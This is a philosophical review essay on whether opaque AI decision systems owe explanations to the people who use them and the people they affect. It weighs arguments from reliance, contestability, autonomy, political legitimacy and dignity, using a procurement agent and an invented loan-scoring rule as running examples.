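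Buijsman cites better results from explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check. In experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), and by Sander de Jong and colleagues (2025), such explanations reduced over-reliance and improved performance. *Dissenting Explanations* notes that Vasconcelos's tasks had answers people could verify with the help of the explanation. Checking answers is much harder with hotel reviews, which people on their own classify correctly at most 62% of the time. The officer could check an explanation that linked to the foundry's delivery records, but not one that only called the foundry unreliable.

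Nicolas Spatola (2024) found another benefit of explanations when he gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that supplied either answers alone or answers with explanations. By Buijsman's account, people who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it just as much when it began to make more mistakes. The more they had relied on it while it was accurate, the worse they did overall. An agent's performance can also get worse, for instance after an update, and an officer who has stopped checking may not notice.

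Buijsman attributes the disappointing results to methods that never gave people understanding. In some of the studies, people who saw explanations became no better at predicting what the system would do with new cases, and most philosophers think that someone who grasps an explanation can predict better. He reasonably concludes that the studies reveal little about what understanding would do.

But researchers could use the same reasoning to excuse any disappointing result unless they measure understanding separately. It also weakens the favourable results, because people who use an explanation to check an answer can do better without understanding the system, just as someone can check a sum without knowing how a calculator works. The experiments by Vasconcelos and de Jong support giving people something to check, but don't show that understanding the system helps.

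Researchers could test that directly by training one group until its members can predict when the system will go wrong, then comparing their decisions with those of people who know only how accurate it is. If Raz is right about deference, the trained group should do better, since its members would know when to overrule the system. None of these experiments made that comparison, so Buijsman is right that the effect of understanding remains largely untested, but he also can't yet count that effect as an advantage.

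### Contesting and correcting errors

Decisions also improve when people can challenge mistakes afterwards. Someone can accept all the facts behind a decision and still object to the reasoning. Suppose the agent dropped the foundry for delivering late twice in March. The owner may agree that he was late but point out that a flood had closed the road. He can't make this argument unless he knows the agent dropped him for lateness, and he couldn't learn that from its data or its accuracy score. Buijsman thinks there is no good alternative to explanation when people need to raise objections like this.

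He considers a proposal by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer (2021) to let people suggest a different rule for the decision and test it against the system's own. But if nobody knows an opaque system's cutoffs, it is hard to say how the new rule differs. A rule isn't better just because it happens to give the owner what he wants.

Developers need explanations too, because they have to stop mistakes from happening again. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. The cause is easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour, but many errors are subtler. Even when developers know the cause, they often can do little except retrain the system on more or different data. Buijsman concedes that the hope of precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have identified parts of neural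 networks that produce particular behaviour, but changing one part can have unintended effects.

Buijsman offers no experiment on whether explanations reduce errors over time, so this part of his reply is less well supported than the part about reliance. An objector could say that developers can record outcomes, look for patterns and retrain the system without knowing why it made any one decision. That is plausible for errors that recur thousands of times, but it does little for the foundry's owner, whose case may never be part of a pattern.

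### When an opaque system does improve results

Buijsman would keep opaque systems, even in high-stakes work, but he wants organisations to avoid having a system propose a decision and a person check it. In one alternative, a system for suspected sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, and the doctor makes a diagnosis that she can explain by the test results. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an AI system replaced one of the usual two radiologists. The system and the remaining radiologist examined the images independently, and a patient had further tests if either found a possible cancer. This saved work and improved cancer detection. A health insurer lets a system approve straightforward claims and sends the rest to employees who decide without its help, so a person can explain every refusal.

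The officer's firm could copy the insurer. The agent would renew orders by itself, but a person who hadn't seen the agent's ranking would decide whether to drop a supplier. The foundry's owner could then get an answer, even though the agent would be just as opaque.

These arrangements avoid the problem of reliance, but they don't show that the ordinary arrangement, in which a person accepts or rejects the system's output, always fails. Buijsman expects an opaque system to have trouble improving results in that arrangement. But he concedes that if one does improve them, despite poor reliance and errors that are hard to correct, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain. If the officer does better work with the agent than she would with a system she understood, he can't argue from outcomes that she should give it up.

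## Understanding as a means of directing one's own life, 2021 to 2026

An opaque system may get better results than any process people could explain and still leave them unable to influence what happens to them. Since 2021, several philosophers have defended explanation for this reason. Most of them treat understanding as a means to control over one's own life, which accurate decisions don't guarantee.

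### An invented loan application

Suppose a lender scores applicants by a simple rule:

score = 2 × (years in current job) + 5 × (months of savings) − 4 × (open credit cards)

"Months of savings" means how long the applicant could live on her savings. The lender requires 20 points. An applicant with three years in her job, two months of savings and one card scores 6 + 10 − 4 = 12, so the lender refuses her. Saving enough for two more months would bring her to 22, while closing the card would bring her only to 16. How she can respond to the refusal depends on what the lender tells her.

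| What the lender tells her | Her next application | This refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She can only guess what to change. | She can complain that she doesn't know why. |
| Her score, 12 out of 20 | She knows how far short she fell, but not what to change. | She can't tell whether 12 is right. |
| "Save two more months" | She can qualify by saving. | She may suspect a mistake if she already has four months of savings. |
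| The rule, her data and the rule's purpose | She can choose among several ways to qualify. | She can check the sum, correct her data and dispute the rule. |

The advice to save is useful, but it leaves out an easier plan. If she closed the card and saved for one more month, she would score 6 + 15 = 21. That might suit someone who finds saving hard and rarely uses her card.

The advice also gives her no way to object to the rule. Suppose the lender explains that it subtracts points for cards because people with more available credit tend to borrow more than they can repay. She can then dispute the rule by answering that she keeps her card for emergencies, and that it would help her keep up the loan payments if her boiler broke. She may be wrong about borrowers in general. She couldn't have made this objection after the other messages, because she wouldn't have known that the card counted.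 From the formula alone, she would have known that it counted but not why, so she could have said only that the rule was bad for her.

### The interest in informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, defends a moral right that could cover this applicant. The argument has five steps:

1. People have a right when limits on decision-makers are necessary to protect a weighty, widespread interest from a standing threat, at a tolerable cost.
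2. People subject to hierarchical institutions that they can't avoid have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
3. Opaque algorithms and complicated rules threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, at a tolerable cost.
5. So these people have a right to explanations.

The account of rights in step 1 comes from Scanlon. Informed self-advocacy is the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to plan one's conduct around their rules. The applicant can save because she knows that saving counts. After a decision, she can get the lender to correct a mistake or an unfair outcome. She can also try to influence future rules.

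In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating schoolteachers, to help decide whom to fire. The model was complicated and proprietary, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. They couldn't work out what they should have done differently, show that the model's result was mistaken, or say what was wrong with using it.

Planning and correction depend on each other. Saving for two months makes sense for the applicant only if she can expect the lender to apply its rule fairly and correct its mistakes.

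In Vredenburgh's account, the right applies only in institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, people at the top set rules for others and have discretion in applying them, but often know little about the interests of those below them. An institution is non-voluntary if people can't avoid its coercive or manipulative power, or if it distributes goods so important that they can't reasonably go without. Courts and welfare offices clearly qualify, and many employers and lenders may. The foundry's owner probably isn't covered, because he can sell his castings to other firms. Her argument applies whether or not an institution uses AI. Her opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a court executes a man who never learns the charge against him.

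She thinks people need different explanations for different purposes. The applicant needs to know the rule both to plan and to object. Planning also requires some general facts about what causes the results the rule rewards, such as which habits help borrowers repay, while objecting requires the main reasons for the rule. European law may require less, since advice like "Save two more months" might satisfy the Court of Justice's test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

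Step 4 is the most doubtful, because audits might protect people just as well by collecting evidence of unfairness. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer, and they might learn their score without ever realising that the test was objectionable, because they don't know what the employer thinks it measures.

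The case also supports another remedy, since Behm never got an explanation and a lawyer helped him. Vredenburgh accepts part of this and wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates. When Indiana tried automating welfare decisions, people received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate". They no longer had a caseworker they could phone to find out which signature they had forgotten.

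Free help from experts also makes explanations more practical to provide and use. A detailed explanation may be too hard for most people to use, a simple one may leave out what they need, and one tailored to each person may be too expensive for the institution. So Vredenburgh asks institutions only for a general description of their rules, with experts to help people apply it.

A general description can be enough to expose a bad rule. An Australian system known as Robodebt looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each recipient's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the system treated her as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when she had no work and properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without knowing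 how the system had processed their own files.

Robodebt's method can be explained in a sentence, but many models are too complicated for that. Vredenburgh suggests that institutions could keep such models and explain them with simpler ones that give similar results. But if a lender's simpler model agreed with its real one for 95 applicants in 100, the other five might act on the simpler model's explanation and be refused again. She would rule out a system this opaque where it imposes harms or withholds entitlements and people can't learn how to comply. Where it distributes benefits, she would accept rougher explanations as long as everyone is equally well placed to use them. This distinction is sensible, but it gives job seekers a weaker right to explanation than the name suggests.

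### Planning before anyone has decided

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, gives a narrower argument, which is mainly about planning:

1. To govern her own life, a person must be able to pursue her goals through deliberate action.
2. When a decision will change her life, she can do this effectively only if she knows what affects the decision.
3. To know this is to grasp the decision's causal explanation.
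4. A system is opaque to her to the extent that she can't grasp the causal explanations of its results.
5. So opaque systems that make life-changing decisions undermine her autonomy.

He adopts a common philosophical account of causal explanation, in which one thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving the other causes alone, goes with a change in the second or in its probability. The applicant's savings explain the lender's refusal, because the lender would have approved her if she'd had two more months of savings. She doesn't need to know how the lender's software represents savings, just as she can use a volume switch without knowing how the amplifier works.

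Vaassen's main example is GOV-1, an invented system that selects people for every government job. It chooses better candidates than any human committee or rival system. It is unbiased, rejected applicants can ask for a decision by other means, and the government is accountable for mistakes. But nobody can tell how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job doesn't know whether to study for higher grades or go abroad on an exchange, or whether she was wrong to leave the student union for an extra mathematics course. She also can't weigh the job against her friendships or learning the sitar, because she doesn't know what she would have to give up to get it.

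GOV-1 is a good counterexample to the view that accuracy is enough, because its opacity harms the student even if it never makes a mistake. The harm begins before she applies, so an explanation sent with a rejection letter would come too late. A secretive human committee could harm her in the same way, and Vaassen would hold it to the same standard.

It is harder to say how much autonomy she loses. For Raz, autonomy requires an adequate range of options, and the student may have many other careers open to her. Most people also plan their careers with only a vague idea of what employers want. Vaassen limits the argument to life-changing decisions and doesn't compare his idea of autonomy in detail with other accounts. The argument is strongest where one system controls nearly every route to something important, as GOV-1 does.

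Vaassen also asks for explanations that are useful rather than complete. Suppose a Twitter name without numerals raises one small group's chances of getting a job by 0.02 per cent and makes no difference to anyone else. The student can ignore that, but she needs to know that people without a degree hardly ever get a job. Automated methods often look for the smallest change that would alter a result, but what counts as small depends on the person. Some families could move house more easily than they could find a better-paid job, and others would find moving harder. Vaassen would therefore offer people a range of realistic changes. He says it is an open question, to be investigated case by case, whether existing methods can reliably supply these for a complicated model. He is more cautious than Vredenburgh, who calls such explanations "both possible and cheap".

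Knowing the criteria can have bad effects too. If GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, ambitious students may join them without learning to argue, and the government will then learn less from membership. If it favours graduates of expensive universities, publishing this mostly helps people who can afford the fees. For these reasons Vaassen doesn't think transparency is worth having regardless of its bad effects. He also says that his argument shows only its instrumental value.

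### A right to reasons outside institutions

Some philosophers defend a broader right that also applies between doctors and patients, or even between friends. They base it on what they call deliberative agency, a person's ability to form judgements and act on plans for reasons of her own. Exercising this ability requires knowledge as well as freedom from coercion. To decide whether to have an operation, a patient needs to know why her doctor recommends it, and perhaps why the doctor relies on a diagnostic system. A page of technical output from that system wouldn't help her.

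On this view, a machine's involvement makes no difference in principle. An overworked doctor who phones a patient to say she needs heart surgery and then hangs up fails her as badly as an opaque program could. But people have a right to knowledge only if it matters to the beliefs and goals central to their lives, and if somebody else has it or is responsible for providing it. A driver has no right to be told about a blocked roundabout, even if knowing about it would save her from being late for a meeting.

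This right might cover the foundry's owner, if losing an old customer upsets his plans and the firm can find out why it happened. But it may cover too much. A man whose girlfriend leaves him has lost something central to his life, and she knows the reason. An explanation would be kind and might help him plan, but he probably has no right to one. Vredenburgh limits the right to institutions that people can't avoid, which rules out this case but also offers little to the foundry's owner.

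### Explaining power to the public

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, thinks that explanations are owed mainly to the political community. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. His argument goes from power to explanation:

1. Governments and companies use AI systems to exercise power over people.
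2. Power is normally permissible only if its holders use it for good ends, use it in the right way, and have the right to use it.
3. They meet the last two conditions only if the political community can find out that they do.
4. The community can't find this out unless they can explain how they decide.
5. So governments and companies that exercise power through AI must be able to explain their decisions.

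In support of step 3, Lazar imagines a town that appoints a thousand special constables to stop people dropping litter. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter but cannot prove that the town appointed him. Lazar concludes that the constable has no authority over the passer-by, because authority depends partly on people being able to know about it.

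This changes who should get an explanation. Someone who could influence bail decisions across the country by adjusting one algorithm would have power that no single judge has. Even if every defendant got the right decision, the public could object that it had never given anyone that power. Lazar therefore says organisations should be able to explain their systems in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow. They don't have to send an explanation with every decision, and they can sometimes explain a system in private to the public's representatives. So a lender worried about applicants gaming its rule could disclose the rule privately to a parliamentary committee, but that wouldn't help our applicant plan.

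Lazar answers the objection that accuracy is enough by arguing that people have good reason to overthrow a wise and kindly dictator simply because he is a dictator. Lazar largely accepts London's point about medicine, because trials can show whether a treatment works, patients often have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. These conditions are often missing when a company or government uses a system to predict how people will behave.

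The argument applies less clearly to private lenders. Lazar distinguishes companies that do a public authority's work, such as platforms that enforce copyright law, from companies that the public merely permits to do business. The first group must meet much the same standards as the state. The second must be able to show that they have permission, but may not have to follow the same procedures. An ordinary lender probably belongs to the second group, so Vredenburgh and Vaassen give the applicant a better case than Lazar does.

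Unlike them, he treats understanding as more than a means to something else. He says that people who can't tell whether others are treating them as equals are not equals. This seems too strong. An employer that keeps all salaries secret can still pay a woman the same as her colleagues, even though she can't tell that it does. A weaker claim would be enough for most of his argument, because citizens who can't check on the powerful can't hold them to account.

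### Trust for one person and autonomy for another

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, tries to settle who needs an explanation by asking what the explanation is for. Cheon holds that developers and organisations have a duty to make the algorithms they use in morally important decisions explicable, unless a stronger duty overrides this one. People who make decisions with an algorithm need explanations for their autonomy, so that they can accept, change or reject its recommendations, while those affected by the decisions need them so that their trust in the system is warranted.

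Sometimes no explanation is needed, as with a pill that tests have shown to be safe and effective and that people know when to take. But Cheon thinks trust involves more than reliance, because people feel betrayed, not just disappointed, when someone they trusted lets them down. To be trustworthy, the people and institutions behind a system must be competent and responsive to the interests of those who rely on them. For a loan, this includes deciding fairly, which outsiders can't check without knowing the basis for the decision.

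Cheon responds to the philosopher Scott Robbins, who thinks that only the person using the algorithm needs an explanation. In Robbins's example, a loan applicant learns that the lender refused her because her debts were too high for her income. She doesn't know enough about lending to judge whether that is a good reason, so Robbins concludes that the explanation gives her no control. Cheon replies that she may also need background knowledge, but she still needs the explanation.

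The reply is right, but it undermines Cheon's division. The applicant can use the explanation to reduce her debts, which gives her more control over her life whether or not she trusts the lender. So autonomy is a reason to explain decisions to her as well as to the loan officer. It may be a better reason than trust, because people could come to trust a lender in other ways. They trust pills because regulators test them, and an independent auditor could perhaps test a lender's fairness. The auditor's certificate might give the applicant good grounds for trust, but she wouldn't learn from it that she should reduce her debts.

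### What explanations can deliver

Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that people can get the explanations these arguments require. Her first worry is that researchers may be unable to identify what made the difference to a complicated system's decision. Her second is that people may be unable to learn the reasons for counting a factor. If a lender counts an applicant's long history of repaying loans in her favour, she may want to know whether that is because it shows that she handles credit responsibly or merely because such histories are more common among rich people. But a program has no reasons of its own, and the company that uses it may keep its reasons secret. Finally, a serious right to explanation would force banks, hospitals, schools and police forces to reveal far more about their decisions than they ever have.

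The worry about reasons is the easiest to answer. The applicant wants to know why the lender adopted the rule, and the lender's staff can tell her. If the lender learned the rule from data, they may be able to say only that cards predict missed payments in its records. That explains little, but she can still dispute it by asking whether the records include people like her. The worry about complicated systems is more serious, and it counts against Vredenburgh and Vaassen to the extent that researchers fail to solve it.

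Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their results instead. This could work well for fairness, since comparing results for different groups can reveal bias, as Krishnan argued. But the applicant couldn't learn from those figures whether to save money or close her card. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on results would serve each purpose people had for explanations, including autonomy.

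Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that opacity in principle erodes autonomy but argues that this does not always make opaque systems wrong to use. Lara challenges the view that a lack of explanations attacks people's dignity by threatening their autonomy. The paper reinterprets the criteria behind that view, concludes that the demand for transparency should be flexible, and derives three principles for regulating opaque systems.

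One reason for flexibility is that an opaque system can also give people more control over their lives. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and all of them would repay it. Under a clear rule, 600 get the loan and the other 400 learn why they were refused. Under an opaque model, 700 get the loan and the other 300 get no explanation. The model gives 100 more people immediate access to money for their plans. But if a quarter of the 400 could use the explanation to qualify later, and nobody refused by the model succeeds on a second try, both systems would eventually help 700 people. Which system is better for autonomy therefore depends partly on how many people can act on what they learn.

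In 2026 Cordasco and Véliz challenged the appeal to informed self-advocacy more directly in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. They argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it independently). But in open-ended decisions, where people have to discover the right criteria and can't set them in advance, reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy. This applies to human decision-makers and, in a similar way, to AI systems. A general requirement to give what they call thick explanations would therefore make decisions systematically worse. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to such explanations. Where organisations do owe them, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust.

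The invented lender doesn't face this conflict because it set its rule in advance, so the applicant can check the explanation by doing the sum. But an editor choosing a first novel may not know what she is looking for until she reads it. If she had to give reasons that any rejected author could check, she might start counting prizes and previous publications, and miss the best book.

How much this damages the right depends on how many important decisions resemble the editor's. Vredenburgh makes her strongest case for the right in welfare offices and criminal courts, which mostly have to apply rules set by others. Employers more often have to discover what makes a good candidate, and she leaves open how far the right covers hiring. She also allows for drawbacks from the start, so a large enough loss of accuracy could defeat the right on her own account. Still, Cordasco and Véliz give a reason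 to expect that loss in a whole class of decisions, which makes it harder to treat such cases as exceptions. The conflict may also be milder for some AI systems than for others. Buijsman cites studies against a general trade-off, but if their tasks had fixed right answers, they wouldn't settle this for open-ended decisions.

### Other routes to the same control

Even where good explanations are available, people might get the same control without them. Suppose the loan applicant goes to a free adviser who knows the lender's rule. The adviser asks what she can give up, then tells her to close the card and save for one more month. He corrects an error in the lender's records and, with other advisers, persuades the lender to stop penalising people for cards they don't use. She gets the loan and never learns the rule.

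The free experts and advocates whom Vredenburgh proposes could do much of this. She wants them both to explain decisions to people and to act for them, but the more they act for people, the less those people need to understand. She also says it is sometimes better to reduce the need for self-advocacy. If only a few routes lead to something everyone wants, opening more routes may do more good than advising people on how to compete. In a city where ten lenders used ten different rules, for example, one unexplained refusal would matter less.

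The adviser can't completely replace the applicant's understanding. Closing the card would mean saving for one month instead of two, but it would also leave her with less to fall back on in an emergency, and only she can say which she prefers. She also needs good reason to think he works for her and not for the lender. So she has to understand her choices and her adviser's loyalties, but she doesn't need to know how the lender calculates scores or why it subtracts four points for a card.

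Knowing the rule would also protect her if the adviser made a mistake or retired, but this benefit shrinks as advisers become more dependable. If her adviser were always available, loyal and right, she would have as much control over her loan as if she had understood everything herself. On the means view, she would lose nothing by not understanding the rule. Anyone who thinks she would still lose something needs an argument that doesn't depend on what she could have done with the knowledge. Vredenburgh later offered one in "Freedom at Work".

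## Understanding as an end, and the appeal to dignity, 2022 to 2026

In *Freedom at Work* (2022), Vredenburgh imagines an unjust society with a few trustworthy, all-knowing oracles. A citizen asks one whether the society will ever be just, and the oracle says it will be within five years. Five years later, an algorithm distributes benefits and burdens and administers the laws. The citizen knows from the oracle's answer that her society is now just, but she doesn't know why, because the system is too complex for anyone except the oracles to understand.

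Vredenburgh thinks many people will find something wrong with this society. The usual argument that people need explanations to contest unfair decisions doesn't account for this reaction, because a perfectly just society makes no unfair decisions. Someone who relies on that argument would have to say that the oracle was mistaken and the society is unjust. Vredenburgh asks readers to suppose that it really is just. If they still object, she argues, explanations must have some value apart from what people can do with them.

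### Taking a stance toward institutions

Vredenburgh explains what the citizen lacks through the idea of a practical orientation, the reflective stance that a person takes toward the institutions she lives under. A teacher may endorse her school system, oppose it, or feel indifferent and follow the prevailing norms. The argument has five steps:

1. People can't help taking some practical orientation toward the institutions that shape their lives.
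2. It is an important kind of freedom to have an orientation that fits what those institutions are really like.
3. Such an orientation consists partly in understanding why the institutions are good or bad.
4. So understanding is part of something that people have reason to value for its own sake, and not just a way of getting it.
5. So understanding has final value, and so do the explanations that people grasp when they understand.

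Step 2 extends Hegel's idea of being at home in one's institutions to institutions that don't deserve endorsement. Vredenburgh compares them to a friend who only pretends to care. It is better to know this and treat him accordingly than to go on enjoying his company.

She gives two main reasons for step 3. First, a person who endorses her school system only out of habit can't say why it deserves her support, so her stance isn't fully her own. Second, no set of rules covers everything a teacher has to decide. A teacher who knows what her school is for can work out how strict to be with a pupil who is often late because of the bus.

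Understanding can lead people to support an institution or to reject it. A pupil who knows why years of schooling are good for children can live those years more freely than one who merely has to turn up. Someone who learns how much school quality depends on pupils' race and class may gain a reason to oppose the system.

In Korsgaard's terms, Vredenburgh thinks understanding has final but not intrinsic value, because its value comes from the value of relating to one's society in a certain way. Tucker would call that value derivative. One could also object to step 4, because part of a valuable thing, such as a single brushstroke in a great painting, need not be valuable for its own sake. Vredenburgh could concede this and keep most of her conclusion. If understanding is part of a fitting stance, a person has to supply that part herself, whereas an adviser can get her a loan.

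The argument may also explain why a purchasing agent differs from fuel injection. Drivers don't have to endorse or oppose fuel injection, and it doesn't put them in a role. The procurement officer's AI agent applies her firm's policies to people she deals with, and she has to decide whether she is willing to work that way. To decide, she needs to know that the finance department favours sellers who accept late payment.

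### What keeps workers in the dark

Vredenburgh requires institutions to give people access to explanations, which people may use or ignore, but not to make everyone understand the institutions. Some people would rather spend their time on other things, and because people differ in what they know and can grasp, the burden of making everyone understand could be intolerable.

She also thinks that technical opacity, where even experts can't explain a system's results, is a smaller threat than most of the debate assumes. People can often judge an institution by its purpose. If nobody should go to jail for lack of bail money, a defendant doesn't need to know why an algorithm set his bail at a particular sum. Sometimes people also need to know the general rules. Indiana's welfare system counted any paperwork error as "failure to cooperate", and Vredenburgh thinks that knowing this helps people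 see, without reading the code, that the system served to police and punish poor residents.

This makes the society with the oracles an unusual case. If its citizens could learn the algorithm's purposes and general rules, they would have most of what Vredenburgh thinks they need, even if nobody could follow the computation. The example therefore works only if the purposes and rules are themselves beyond human understanding, which is rare in workplaces.

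Vredenburgh argues that in real workplaces, isolation and loss of control do more harm. Her example comes from Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's book *Ghost Work* (2019). Uber used software to check drivers' selfies against their photos on file. If a driver had shaved off his beard, the software might flag a mismatch and send both pictures to someone like Ayesha, a worker in Hyderabad who was paid to judge whether they showed the same man. Other workers label images without knowing that they are building a database, let alone what it is for. Platforms generally don't give these workers a way to talk to one another, and often hide the rules for refusing payment or suspending an account. Vredenburgh acknowledges that the workers share more tips and help than one might expect.

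AI can also change what a job requires without anyone explaining the change. Suppose an employer uses a system that predicts which applicants will stay for five years. Over time, managers may start to define a good employee as one who stays that long. Vredenburgh compares this to schools where teachers have to "teach to the test". Some workers then follow the new standard without asking what it is for, while others follow it despite disagreeing with it, so their actions conflict with their values.

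Automated instructions make it harder for workers to ask for a reason. Many human managers don't explain their orders, but a worker knows whom to ask. Uber did not show drivers a passenger's destination or the fare before they accepted a ride, and it used badges and misleading messages about demand to keep them working.

Better tools for explaining models would therefore do little for Ayesha, who mainly needs to know what her work is for and to be able to talk to other workers. The officer is better placed because she can ask the finance department what it told the agent.

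### If the society were certain to stay just

Someone who objects to the society with the oracles may simply fear that it will go wrong. The oracle said only that the society would become just, and citizens who don't know why it is just may not notice if it stops being so. If the oracle added that it would stay just forever, some unease would probably remain, perhaps because people can't fully believe the promise. They have learned from experience that secret rules allow someone to cheat, and a philosopher can't remove that suspicion by stipulating that nothing will go wrong.

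They may also object to having no say. Vredenburgh doesn't mention whether the citizens can get rid of the algorithm. If they could vote every year to keep or replace it, and this removed the unease, the original objection would have been about power, much like Lazar's complaint about the kindly dictator.

A better test compares two societies that are equally just, will remain so, and give their citizens the same control. In one, anyone interested can find out why the laws are fair, while in the other only the oracles know. Most people would probably prefer the first society. That preference can't rationally rest on concerns about mistakes or power, because the two societies don't differ in either. Unless habit or something similar explains it, the preference is some evidence that understanding is valuable as an end.

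But even a tiny value can break a tie. Suppose the society that people can understand imprisons one person wrongly each year, and the other imprisons nobody wrongly. It would be hard to tell the prisoner that his fellow citizens' understanding was worth his imprisonment. On a conference poster for *Freedom at Work*, Vredenburgh claims that explanations are morally weighty even against claims of fairness. Her thought experiment can't support this, because it describes a society where nobody has to give up any fairness.

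The comparison with the false friend doesn't settle the matter either, since only the friend deceives. A closer comparison is a man who learns from an oracle that his neighbour is a true friend, but can't recognise anything the neighbour does as friendly. However certain he is of the friendship, he can't thank his neighbour for anything in particular or return a kindness in a way that fits it.

This may be the best case for Vredenburgh's view, because it does not rely on fear of error. Its strength depends on how closely people's relations with institutions should resemble friendship. Hegel thought they should resemble it considerably. Someone who only wants the tax office to send her refund on time may disagree, and the argument does not show that she is mistaken.

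### Whether unexplainable systems are dehumanizing

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, similarly argues that explanations are intrinsically valuable, because unexplainable systems can be dehumanizing. He offers three arguments for this, from participation, knowledge and actualization, and holds that each is compelling by itself. He also accepts that explanations can promote fairness, trust, accountability and good governance.

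One can build a simple argument of each kind from older ideas. An argument from participation might start with Hegel's litigants, who are present in court but can't follow their own case. A person can't take part in a decision if he doesn't know what is at issue, so an unexplainable system reduces him to an object for other people to process. However, a prisoner might understand his sentence perfectly even though the court never let him speak. Participation also requires a chance to speak, which may matter more than understanding.

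An argument from knowledge could begin with Aristotle's claim that people naturally desire to know. A lender may hold four hundred facts about an applicant who knows nothing about how the lender uses them. This imbalance may be part of what people mean when they complain that an institution treated them like a row in a table. But dentists know more about their patients' teeth than the patients do, and hardly anyone finds that dehumanizing. The applicant may instead be objecting to the lender's power over her, or to its refusal to answer her questions.

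On actualization, Mill's comparison of the mind to a muscle suggests that people who live among decisions they can't understand will get too little practice in judging. This is a weaker reason to explain any particular system, because the officer can also develop her judgement by studying metallurgy or by choosing suppliers for a different part of the business.

Colaner's premise also leaves it unclear whether explanations are "intrinsically" good. If they are good because they prevent dehumanization, they seem to be a means of preventing it, just as they can be a means to fairness. To be valuable as ends, they would have to be part of treating someone as a human being. This is plausible for a criminal court, where giving the defendant reasons is part of judging him, but much less plausible for a spam filter.

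### When the only reason is that "the AI said so"

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, try to say what treating someone properly involves. They follow Korsgaard in thinking that a moral duty must have authority over everyone it concerns. If a small business owner demands that a bank employee judge her loan application on its merits, she must accept that he could demand the same of her if she worked at the bank and he were the applicant. They share the reasons behind the duty and could, in principle, change places.

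Brand and Nannini think an AI system can't take part in this relationship because it doesn't justify its actions by moral norms as people do, and it doesn't share human vulnerability or the fear of death. So the duty to treat the applicant fairly remains with the employee. If he approves a system's recommendation without knowing the reasons for it, the only reason he can give is that "the AI said so", and Brand and Nannini conclude that he is acting as the system's instrument. An explanation lets him consider the reasons, adopt them if they fit his principles, and reject the recommendation if they don't.

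They regard providing explanations as a duty as well as something people have a right to. They cite the philosopher Simone Weil, who held that obligations come before rights. This could matter in practice, because a bank can have a duty to give its employee reasons even if no applicant asks for them.

Brand and Nannini call the moral value of explainable AI "instrumental" because it helps people act as agents and fulfil their duties to one another. But they hold that acting for reasons one knows and accepts is part of being an agent. So the explanation is a means, and the understanding it produces is part of agency. An explanation can produce that understanding only if it is true, and they note that whether common methods give true explanations is still disputed.

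But an employee who follows an opaque system may have a better reason than "the AI said so". Suppose the officer tells the foundry's owner that the agent has chosen suppliers for two years, that its choices have led to fewer late deliveries than hers did, and that an independent auditor found no bias. The officer has weighed these facts herself, so Raz would say that she relies on her own judgement when she follows the agent. She isn't the agent's tool, just as a nurse who gives a dose that a pharmacist has checked isn't the pharmacist's tool. Brand and Nannini are therefore wrong to say that approving opaque advice is always effectively arbitrary.

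Her answer is still flawed because it defends her practice of following the agent but doesn't address this foundry. Suppose the agent is right in 95 of every 100 decisions to drop a supplier. The officer could give the same answer to all 100 owners, including the five the agent dropped by mistake. If the foundry's owner replies that a flood had closed the road, she can't tell him whether that matters.

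Well-grounded trust can therefore give a decision-maker sufficient reason to act without giving the person affected a sufficient answer. The difference matters most in roles where judging people is part of the job. A judge might pass whatever sentence her clerk recommends because appeal courts upheld 98 of his last 100 recommendations. She would have an excellent reason to expect the sentence to stand, but the prisoner could still complain that she never judged him.

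A good record also can't show whether it is decent to drop a supplier of eleven years without a word. Kant would have the officer decide that for herself.

### What the word "dignity" adds

Brand and Nannini's argument is about duties and agency, but people who object to opaque systems often appeal to dignity instead. Philosophers in medical ethics have long disagreed about whether such appeals add anything. In *Dignity is a useless concept*, Macklin (2003) argued that they are either vague restatements of more precise ideas or mere slogans, and that dignity means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. For example, according to an essay in the US President's Council on Bioethics' collection *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, Macklin thinks people who want patients to die with dignity usually want them to be able to make their own decisions about treatment.

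In *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about appeals to dignity in AI ethics. The EU's AI Act mentions dignity six times without explicitly defining it. People have appealed to dignity to argue both for and against robots that care for the elderly. According to Rueda and colleagues, the word often stands in for a more concrete concern, such as equality, autonomy or the avoidance of harm, and it can arouse strong feelings without supplying an argument.

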